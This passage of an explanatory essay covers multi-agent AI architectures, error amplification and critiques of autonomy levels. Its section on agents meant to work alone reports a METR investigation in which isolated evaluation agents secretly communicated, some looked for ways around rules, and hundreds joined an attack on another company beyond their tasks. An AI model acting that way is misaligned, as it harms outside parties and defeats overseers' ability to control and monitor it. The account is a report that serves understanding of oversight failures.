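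Parallel agents work without interference, but they are less locally autonomous than they look when their outputs are merged. If three agents each write a report on the same company and a program joins the texts, each agent fully controls its own draft but has no control over the finished report, which also depends on the other drafts and the merging rule. By contrast, each of the three ships that tuned their own radars had a separate goal, and its choice took effect directly. Three coding agents that each repair a different program would be a much closer match to the ships, as would a single agent that does a whole task alone.

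### A comparison of five architectures

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Most of the researchers worked at Google. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the figures below come from a later version unless stated otherwise.

| Architecture | How it works | Size in the main experiment |
|---|---|---|
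| Single agent | One agent does everything | 1 agent, up to 10 steps |
| Independent | Agents work without contact, and a program joins their outputs | 3 agents |
| Centralised | An orchestrator assigns work, checks the results and combines them | 1 orchestrator and 3 sub-agents, up to 5 rounds |
| Decentralised | Peers debate and settle on a joint answer | 3 agents, 3 rounds of debate |
| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs sub-agents that can also message one another | As centralised, with some peer messages |

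These architectures differ mainly in who can communicate with whom, whereas the Texas labels depend on who decides. If the sub-agents in a hybrid team only exchange information, the orchestrator still makes all the assignments, so the hybrid and centralised teams have the same triple.

Kim and colleagues ran each architecture with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, keeping the instructions and tools the same. They used six sets of tasks:

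- **Finance-Agent:** questions that would take a financial expert 15 to 30 minutes.
- **BrowseComp-Plus:** research questions that require information from several websites.
- **PlanCraft:** making objects in the game Minecraft in the right order.
- **Workbench:** office jobs such as managing email and calendars.
- **SWE-bench Verified:** repairing faults in real software.
- **Terminal-Bench:** jobs that an agent does by typing commands to a computer.

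A team can do better than one agent just by doing more work. To control for this, Kim and colleagues matched the architectures' reasoning budgets at an average of about 4,800 tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. A team therefore had to split its budget among its members and use some of it for messages.

The single agent and the teams do not look fully matched. The single agent could take at most 10 steps, while three sub-agents under an orchestrator could take 3 × 5 × 3 = 45 between them. Centralised teams also had nearly the same overall success rate as the single agent, but only about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens. Any bias probably favours the teams, so the results where they did worse than the single agent are more convincing than those where they did better.

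### Where teams gained and lost

The next table shows the single agent's average success rate on the four original sets of tasks, and the percentage by which each kind of team was above or below it. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% would count as +50%.

| Tasks | Single agent | Independent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | 34.9% | +57% | +81% | +75% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 31.8% | −35% | 0% | +9% |
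| Workbench | 62.9% | −11% | −1% | +6% |
| PlanCraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% | −42% |

The financial questions are easy to divide among agents. One agent can study news and regulation while a second reads company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations. A single agent has to do these tasks one after another, and in the runs that Kim and colleagues examined, it searched too narrowly.

Crafting an object in PlanCraft may take only three steps: look up the recipe, move the materials into place and craft. A centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, although the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. Only the third agent's work was necessary. The messages between agents took up tokens that a single agent could have used for planning.

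All four kinds of team did 2% to 15% worse than a single agent on SWE-bench Verified. On Terminal-Bench, independent teams did about as well as a single agent and centralised teams did 19% worse. Across all six sets of tasks, the average effect of using a team was −0.3%, but the effects ranged from −70% to +81%. As with the radars, the best arrangement depended on the situation.

Larger teams also use more turns to coordinate. A single agent needed about 7 turns per task, a centralised team 28 and a hybrid team 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their averages and estimate that six agents would need about 69 turns and ten agents about 157.

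### Is there a point at which extra agents stop helping?

Kim and colleagues conclude that a team is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds at more than about 45% of the tasks, because there is less room for improvement while coordination adds just as much overhead. They checked this threshold on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it correctly predicted whether a team would help for 15 of 16 combinations of model and task set.

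That check is weaker than it sounds. Each score came from only 20 tasks, so it could easily be 20 percentage points too high or too low. The published scores reproduce the result if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent. But the best of four uncertain scores will often beat a low single-agent score by luck.

The statistical support is also less direct than Kim and colleagues suggest. After they corrected for having only six sets of tasks, the main result that remained significant was that the single agent's success rate predicts success in general, which mostly shows that some tasks are easier than others. The result that would show extra agents helping less as the single agent improves had a corrected p-value of 0.105, above the usual threshold of 0.05. They did still find a significant related effect, in which architectures with a high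 score for "error amplification" did relatively worse where a single agent was already successful.

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026), describes the threshold as a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle, which is easier to defend. A designer can measure how well one agent does before paying for four, and should be more sceptical of a team if the single agent already does quite well.

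Predicting which team to use is harder. Kim and colleagues' formula picked the best architecture for 87% of held-out configurations, each a combination of model, architecture and task set. They also tried it on BrowseComp-Plus with three newer models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash. It chose the hybrid team for all three, but a centralised or decentralised team did better each time.

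### What does "17.2 times" measure?

The paper's best-known figures concern how errors spread. In *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, a Google article about the paper's first version, Kim and Liu (2026) defined error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They reported that independent teams amplified errors by up to 17.2 times and centralised teams by 4.4 times, and described architecture as a safety feature.

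The single agent failed at an average of 53.4% of the tasks, so independent teams cannot have failed 17.2 times as often, which would be a failure rate of more than 900%.

The later version separates two measures. Task-level error amplification is an ordinary ratio:

task-level error amplification = team's failure rate ÷ single agent's failure rate

Calculated from the reported averages, this ratio is 63.0/53.4 ≈ 1.18 for independent teams and 53.7/53.4 ≈ 1.01 for centralised ones. Kim and colleagues give a range of about 1.1 to 1.3.

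The figures of 17.2 and 4.4 are now called trace-level error amplification. They estimate, from the text of each run, how much extra work coordination failures cause. Decentralised teams scored 7.8 and hybrid teams 5.1. It remains unclear what the independent agents' score of 17.2 means, because those agents don't coordinate, and Kim and colleagues recorded no coordination failures for them.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), which also cites the 17.2, includes a theorem that helps show how far this number is from a failure rate. If n agents do separate parts of a task, their errors are independent, and one uncorrected error spoils the result, then the whole task can fail at most n times as often as one part. For three agents the limit is 3 times, far below 17.2. The three separate decision-makers that were each right 90% of the time had a 27.1% chance of failure, 2.7 times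 the figure for one agent.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 180 | 260 |
| Sets of tasks | 4 | 6 |
| Variation in performance that the formula explained | 51% | 37%, or 41% with a different measure of model ability |
| Error amplification, independent teams | 17.2 | 17.2 at trace level, about 1.2 at task level |
| Error amplification, centralised teams | 4.4 | 4.4 at trace level, about 1.0 at task level |

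The task-level figures in the last two rows are the ratios calculated above. On these figures, using an orchestrator is still better than merging answers without a check, but by a much smaller margin than the figures of 17.2 and 4.4 suggest.

### Why teams go wrong

Kim and colleagues sorted errors into four kinds and compared how common each was.

| Kind of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
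|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself or its own premises | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% |
| Letting small numerical errors build up | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Leaving out earlier information that it needed | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% |
| Misunderstandings and conflicts between agents | None | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

Orchestrators and debating peers evidently catch many mistakes, whereas independent agents do not because their design includes no step for comparing outputs. Yet centralised teams succeeded at 46.3% of tasks on average and single agents at 46.6%, so problems with coordination seem to have cancelled out the benefit of checking. Hybrid teams had the highest rate of coordination failures, 12.4%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to a procedure too complex for the agents to follow reliably.

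Their analysis builds on a 2025 taxonomy by Mert Cemri and colleagues, which lists 14 ways such teams fail and groups them under poor specification, misalignment between agents, and inadequate verification. For example, an orchestrator may hand out a vague task, two agents may work from different assumptions, or nobody may check the final answer. A clear triple does not prevent these failures, because all three can happen in a team whose members agree completely about who is in charge.

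Some agents also fail to help one another. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a turn-based setting where helping a teammate had no downside for the helper and the agents were explicitly told to cooperate. More capable models were not reliably more cooperative. Martin and Barber could build cooperation into their ships' decision procedures, but a developer who uses language models has to test whether the agents cooperate.

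In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang says that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two share the work. This is a much larger loss than Kim and colleagues found on SWE-bench Verified. Sharing one job between two equals may be especially difficult, since each has to keep track of what the other is changing.

Dividing a task by speciality doesn't necessarily help either. *OpenAI single-agent LLM architecture reduces computational overhead relative to multi-agent orchestration* describes a simulated Mars rover with separate agents for telemetry, terrain, risk and mission planning. A single agent given all the information was much faster and used far fewer tokens. It also made slightly more correct decisions, but that difference was not statistically significant. The rover's terrain affects its risks and its plans, so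 the specialist agents probably had to pass each other much of the information the single agent already had.

### Does debate beat a simple vote?

The alternative to debate that takes the least computation is self-consistency, in which one model answers the same question several times and the most common answer is chosen. According to Kim and colleagues, a 2023 study by Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat such methods, and that its benefits depended heavily on the task and the settings.

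Kim and colleagues found that decentralised teams succeeded at 47.7% of tasks and independent teams at 37.0%, but the difference could come from debate, voting or both. The decentralised agents debated and voted, while the independent agents never voted because the program joined their outputs without comparing them. A fair test would have one group vote without discussion and another discuss before voting, with the same number of tokens for each.

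Debate between agents is likely to give mixed results. A vote is useful when members make different mistakes, and debate can weaken this advantage by making their answers depend on one another. An agent with a sound argument can persuade two others to drop a wrong answer, but a bad argument can also be persuasive enough to make them drop a right one. *General Collaborative Intelligence*, a review of systems in which agents criticise and revise one another's proposals, warns that a whole group can adopt a belief that one agent invented. It recommends checking the agents' conclusions against evidence from sensors.

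Debate can also remove the warning that split votes provide. Split votes could have alerted an officer to nearly all of group B's mistakes. If the ships had debated until they agreed, the officer would have seen no split votes, whether the agreed plan was right or wrong. A team could preserve the warning by recording each agent's answer before the debate starts.

Whether voting helps also depends on the kind of task. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which it helped on short, self-contained problems, with five agents reaching 89% on HumanEval, a set of programming exercises. In longer tasks, each agent's actions change what it sees next. After 10 interactions, the agents' pictures of the situation overlapped by only 34%, so they may no longer be voting on the same question.

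### Do different models make different mistakes?

Using different models is the obvious way to avoid errors that copies of one model share. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Centralised mixed teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than comparable teams that used only the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

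This is weak evidence about shared mistakes. Twelve of the 13 teams combined a stronger and a weaker model from the same company, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 nano, so the models differed more in ability than in origin. The only team with models from two companies had an orchestrator from Google and sub-agents from OpenAI, and none of the debating teams mixed models from different companies. The comparisons are also inconsistent. In one, a team with a weaker Claude orchestrator and stronger Claude sub-agents beats an all-strong team by 31%, while in another the same team scores a percentage point lower.

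NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* is more favourable to mixing models. In its experiments with eight agents, teams that combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than teams that used only one model. NTT Research's explanation is that GPT-4o relied more on its own observations, while GPT-5.4 considered more alternative interpretations. This is a company laboratory's summary of its own work. The results show that a mixture can help, but because both models come from OpenAI, they don't show how often models from different developers fail together.

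A more direct way than team scores to test whether models make independent errors is to give two models the same questions and count how often both are wrong. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 1% of questions. If both are wrong on 5%, about half of each model's errors coincide with the other's. It also matters whether they give the same wrong answer, because different wrong answers would at least alert an overseer to a problem.

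Models can also share an error because they have the same information, and mixing models does not correct this. Three models from three companies may give the same false answer if they all read the same false web page.

### Agents that were supposed to work alone

All these comparisons assume that agents follow the design. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it meant to isolate completely from one another. Under this design, each agent was locally autonomous for its own task, more clearly so than the parallel agents in Kim and colleagues' experiment, because nobody was going to merge its answer with the others'.

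According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

The group also developed an organisation that nobody had designed. One agent began assigning work to others and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments made while it was active. The recipients often passed parts of the work on. METR examined 30 agents chosen at random and found that 9 had received work traceable to that agent. The agents also adopted terms such as "veto" and "stop" to manage their joint work, although the Texas notation cannot represent either.

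That agent resembled a master, but OpenAI had not given it any authority. The arrangement grew out of requests and offers of help, without the formal agreement that the ships needed. Some agents risked failing at their own tasks by joining experiments meant to gain information for the group. An agent concerned only with its own goal would have had no reason to do this.

The agents went wrong for shared reasons. Many of those that first looked for a way around the rules had accidentally been given impossible tasks. Agents also shared a false belief about how the evaluation would score them, and they spent much of their joint effort on a check that OpenAI had not included. This is a large-scale common-cause error, and communication probably helped to spread it.

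METR's account has limits. Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts. This was too much to read, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. Their data also missed a small part of the activity, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report. These limits cast little doubt on the basic finding that agents designed to work separately did not do so.

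The radar simulator could cut off communication between ships, because a ship without a radio had no other way to send a message. OpenAI's agents had many more possible ways to communicate, so isolating them depended on the designers closing every channel. The label "locally autonomous" described how OpenAI intended the agents to work. An overseer who took it as a description of how they behaved would have watched each agent separately and had no reason to look for messages between them.

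## Should levels of autonomy be replaced by something else?

Some engineers would stop using levels altogether. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), a Defense Science Board task force of independent advisers told the US Defense Department to abandon them. It had reviewed many department-funded studies of levels and concluded that they gave designers little help.

### The Defense Science Board's objections

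The Board's main complaint was that levels focus attention on the computer, when success depends on how well the computer and its operator work together. One system can also be at several levels at once, because a person may control some functions while the computer handles others, yet the idea of levels suggests that a vehicle can stay at one level for a whole mission.

The task force blamed much of this on a misuse of Sheridan's scale. The scale provided terms for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, but later users treated its levels as milestones in developing a more advanced machine. Sheridan's later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, supports this reading. In it, he explains that he and Verplank wanted to counter the popular idea that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended to give guidance on design.

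According to the Board, treating levels as milestones led to brittle designs that needed extra staff. It cites military drones, for which planners had expected to keep 20 combat air patrols in the air. Demand rose to 85, running day and night, and each patrol often needed 170 people to support it. Automation therefore did not remove the need for staff, but this is weak evidence against levels, because such a large rise in demand would have strained almost any design.

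The Board proposed that designers examine a system from three points of view instead:

| View | What the designers decide | Example for the three ships |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | How people and computers share the work of vehicle operators, team leaders and mission commanders | Agents tune each radar, but an officer decides where the ships sail |
| Time | How this division changes between the start, middle and end of a mission | Officers choose the frequency band before sailing, and agents retune at sea |
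| Trade-offs | What the system loses when one part of it improves | A plan that is perfect for known positions fails when the fishing boat moves |

The third view covers five trade-offs, and the Texas labels deal mainly with the one between centralised and distributed action. The Board's complaint about whole missions doesn't apply to them, because each label covers a single goal and can change while the system runs. But they still describe who decides, not how well the parties work together.

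The Board called its framework a starting point and didn't test it against levels of autonomy. Three years later, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to industry, repeated the recommendation. This shows official interest in the framework, but not that any programme used it to design a better system.

### Autonomy as more than one quantity

The Board's advice prompted Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”*, to make a more general case. They argue that a single scale can't measure autonomy because the word covers both self-sufficiency (ability) and self-directedness (freedom). A mismatch between the two causes different problems depending on its direction:

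| | Little freedom | Much freedom |
|---|---|---|
| **Little ability** | The machine is a burden on its operators | People trust it too much |
| **Much ability** | People make too little use of it | People may not understand what it is doing |

The early Mars rovers had much ability and little freedom. NASA feared the cost of a failure, so a large team of engineers directed them in detail. The last cell of the table describes a problem even though ability and freedom match, because people can't anticipate or correct the actions of a capable machine that works silently.

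Bradshaw and colleagues also object that levels don't always have a clear order. One ship's agent might always find a good frequency but have to ask before using it, while another might often choose badly but never ask. The first is more self-sufficient and the second more self-directed, so neither is simply more autonomous. This is a serious problem for any scale that mixes self-sufficiency with self-direction. It is less serious for the Texas labels, which concern only freedom to decide, and for the SAE levels for cars, which concern the roles of the driver and the system.

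Their other main argument is that autonomy depends on the machine, the work and the situation together, so engineers cannot add it to a machine as a component. A home thermostat runs well by itself in a house, but its designers did not build it to work outdoors in Antarctica. A level can allow for this only if it comes with a statement of the conditions, as SAE's level 4 does.

Bradshaw and colleagues also cite the "law of stretched systems", the principle that people use any improvement in a system to demand more from it. The growth in drone patrols fits this pattern. A designer who expects a higher level of autonomy to reduce staffing may therefore be disappointed even if the technology works.

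### When fixed levels get in the way

An organisation that fixes levels in advance can also restrict how people and machines share a task. Jamieson and Skraaning give an example from a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airline cockpits. Several airlines first defined levels of automation as a simple ladder in their policies. After some experience, they concluded that no such ladder existed, because pilots can select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently. They then changed their policies to let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

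If a cockpit had four features that could each be on or off independently, there would be 16 combinations. Four of them would have exactly one feature on. A ladder of autonomy levels would have to either rank these four for no good reason or put them on the same level, and then a pilot could not tell from the level which feature was on.

Jamieson and Skraaning also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling. A speaker whose technical group had discussed levels over five or six meetings asked whether anyone in the room found them useful, and nobody said yes. This is only an anecdote, and the airlines' experience is better evidence because they had tried the levels in operation before giving them up.

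### How coactive design works

Coactive design is the most fully developed alternative. It starts with the work that people and machines do together and what each needs from the other to do it. Johnson and colleagues call this relationship interdependence and distinguish necessary help from optional help. For example, a robot that can't lift a heavy box alone needs a second lifter, while a robot that can find its own way doesn't need a person to warn it about a wet floor, though the warning may prevent a fall.

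The method has five steps:

1. Divide the task into smaller steps and list the knowledge, skills and other resources that each one requires.
2. Choose who will do the work, and rate how well that party can manage each step alone.
3. Rate how far each of the other parties could help, then repeat the ratings with a different party doing the work.
4. For each kind of help worth supporting, work out what the parties must be able to observe, predict and direct.
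5. Build the displays, messages and controls that this requires, and check whether they have disturbed any other part of the joint work.

Observability means the parties can see relevant facts about one another and the task. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the others to plan around it. Directability means each can influence what the others do, through orders, suggestions or warnings. Directability is broader than intervention in Barber and Martin's sense, which excludes warnings because they only change what an agent believes.

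### An interdependence table for ship 2

Suppose interference forces ship 2's agent to find a new frequency. The ship's position sensor has failed, but its radio works. An officer knows that a rescue helicopter needs one frequency kept clear. The ratings below are for an arrangement in which ship 2's agent does the work. Johnson and colleagues use four colours for each set of ratings, but the table uses words instead.

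| Step | Ship 2's agent does the work | Ship 1's agent helps | The officer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate the other radars | Needs help, because its sensor has failed | Must help, by sending positions | Can't help |
| Rule out reserved frequencies | Needs help, because it knows the usual list but not about the rescue | Can't help | Must help |
| Find the best frequency | Can do it, but not reliably | Could make it more reliable, by running a second search | Could make it faster, by suggesting a frequency that worked before |
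| Retune the radar | Can do it | Can't help | Can't help |
| Check the result | Needs help, because it can measure only the interference on ship 2 | Must help, by reporting the interference on ship 1 | Could make it more reliable, by watching all the displays |

Ship 3's agent would also need a column, with nearly the same ratings as ship 1's. The next table lists the design requirements that follow from the three kinds of necessary help.

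| Help | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship 1's agent sends positions | Ship 2's agent can see how old each position is | It knows when the next update will arrive | It can ask for a new reading |
| The officer protects the rescue frequency | The officer can see which frequencies the agent is considering | The officer knows how long the agent will wait before retuning | The officer can remove a frequency from the list |
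| Ship 1's agent checks the result | Ship 2's agent can see the interference on ship 1 | Ship 1's agent knows when ship 2 will retune | Ship 1's agent can ask ship 2 to change back |

These tables include things the Texas triple leaves out, such as the officer's power to refuse a frequency and the information needed to use that power. But they don't show who has the final say if ship 1's agent asks ship 2 to change back and the officer wants it to stay on its current frequency, since both have a way to influence ship 2. The triple would show this if the officer were master. A designer could reasonably use the triple to assign authority and the tables to work out what each party needs.

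The method also takes a lot of work. Five steps and three parties, with each party performing each step in turn, require 45 ratings. Eight ships and an officer would require 405 for the same steps. Two designers could also disagree about many of these, because a rating such as "could make it more reliable" is partly a matter of judgement.

### Trying the method on a robot

Johnson and colleagues used coactive design in the 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Each team controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a slow connection. The robot had to cross rough ground, drive a car and attach a hose to a tap. DARPA limited how much data teams could send, to encourage them to make their robots more independent. Johnson's team sent more data and accepted a penalty so that a human operator could take part.

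The team first tried to automate picking up the hose by recording a successful sequence of movements and playing it back. This often failed because the robot couldn't tell whether it had gripped the hose, and playing the whole sequence at once gave the operator no chance to check. They then let the operator preview each movement and change, repeat or skip it.

In the five runs of the hose task, the team used 50 recorded sequences. Half needed no intervention, and eight failed, but the operator recovered from all eight. The operator gave 99% of commands to the robot's arms through an easy graphical control. The team had also kept an awkward method of moving each joint separately, and Johnson and colleagues say they would have failed three runs without it. A designer working from a fixed level of autonomy might well have removed that method because the operator rarely needed it.

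The team came first among 26, scoring 52 of 60 points to the runner-up's 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so the winner's advantage did not come from falling less. The result shows that a team can use coactive design to build a very good system under pressure, but not how much the method contributed, because the winning engineers had invented it and may simply have been better than their rivals. Johnson and colleagues accept that a creative designer could have thought of the same controls without the method.

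### The case for keeping levels

David Kaber, an industrial engineer, is a prominent defender of levels who also criticises them. His 2018 review opened a special issue of a cognitive engineering journal, which EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* describes as an attempt to help research catch up with fast-moving technology. His later summary, *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods* (2019), called for detailed accounts of how people respond to different levels, which designers could use to build more precise frameworks. As an example, he specified the SAE levels for cars more closely.

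Jamieson and Skraaning, in a commentary on the review, report that Kaber would keep levels in the meantime because they are convenient and researchers have nothing better to offer designers. Jamieson and Skraaning reply that a convenient model is of little use if its predictions are poor, particularly where safety is at stake, and that a bad model can delay the search for a better one. Kaber partly agrees, since he accepts that levels matter little for design if they have no connection to how people perform.

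Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether finer levels would predict performance better. Kaber thinks they would. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone could collect enough data, and quote a warning from 1985 that the necessary data did not exist and probably never would. The number of possible designs supports their doubt. Three levels for each of Parasuraman and colleagues' four functions would give 81 combinations, and ten levels would give 10,000. Researchers could test only a small fraction of these with professional crews.

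In another commentary, *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) took a middle position. He argued that simplifying the model in some ways and elaborating it in others could meet some of Kaber's concerns. Wickens helped to create the four-function model and worked on the later meta-analysis of 18 experiments, so he was defending his own research. Even Jamieson and Skraaning, who dispute the meta-analysis's relevance to complex work, accept that it supports predictions for simple work.

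Levels have other uses that don't depend on predicting performance. They let a buyer compare two products without studying either in detail, and they give a designer a rough idea to refine. They also let lawmakers attach stricter duties to systems that leave less to people, as China has done for cars. Feng and colleagues' proposed certificates for AI agents depend on levels too.

An interdependence table would be a poor substitute for levels when a court or an inspector needs to know which duties apply, because its 45 ratings don't give a single answer. Levels can provide a clear boundary, but manufacturers can then design or advertise a product as just below it, as Chinese carmakers did with their "L2.9" systems.

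### High automation with high human control

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions, so a design can be high on both. He rejects the assumption, common to many scales, that more automation must mean less human control. Händler's classification of language-model systems also separates users' influence from the agents' freedom, but Shneiderman's claim is about what designers should aim for.

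For example, an officer could mark the rescue frequency as closed, decide which ship's radar matters most, and preview any plan before the ships adopt it. The computer could then search thousands of combinations that no person would have time to compare. The officer would control the outcome better than by tuning three radars by hand, even though the computer did far more of the work.

This works because the officer and the computer make different decisions. The officer sets the priorities and limits, and the computer finds frequencies that satisfy them. For a single choice, such as which of two acceptable frequencies to use, more discretion for the computer still means less for the officer. Sheridan and Verplank's scale ranks ways of sharing one decision, so Shneiderman's claim is compatible with it but counts against using it to rank a whole system.

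The need for speed also limits the claim. If the ships had to retune within a tenth of a second, the officer could set limits beforehand and review the result afterwards, but would not have time to preview the plan. Designers would have to choose between a preview and a fast response.

### Describing, predicting and regulating

Critics and defenders of levels often have different purposes in mind, and evidence against using them for one purpose may not matter for another.

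| Purpose | When a level succeeds | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Describing a system | Different people assign it the same level | Its functions may be at several levels at once |
| Predicting performance | People perform as the level suggests they will | The evidence from trained professionals is thin and mixed |
| Regulating | Everyone can tell which duties apply | Manufacturers can stay just below a boundary |

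The Board mostly criticized a fourth use, planning the development of new machines, and accepted that Sheridan's scale had been a reasonable way to describe machines. Jamieson and Skraaning concentrate on prediction. Bradshaw and colleagues go further and doubt that any single order of levels can describe autonomy.

Kaber's dispute with Jamieson and Skraaning is the easiest to settle by experiment. Researchers could publish predictions from a more detailed scale, then test them on professional crews doing realistic work. An experiment couldn't refute SAE's line between levels 2 and 3 in the same way, because SAE uses the line to assign responsibilities, not to make predictions.

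However, regulators can't ignore prediction entirely. SAE's definition of level 3 makes the driver's duty to take over clear, but that duty is reasonable only if drivers can take over in time, and only evidence about how people perform can establish that.
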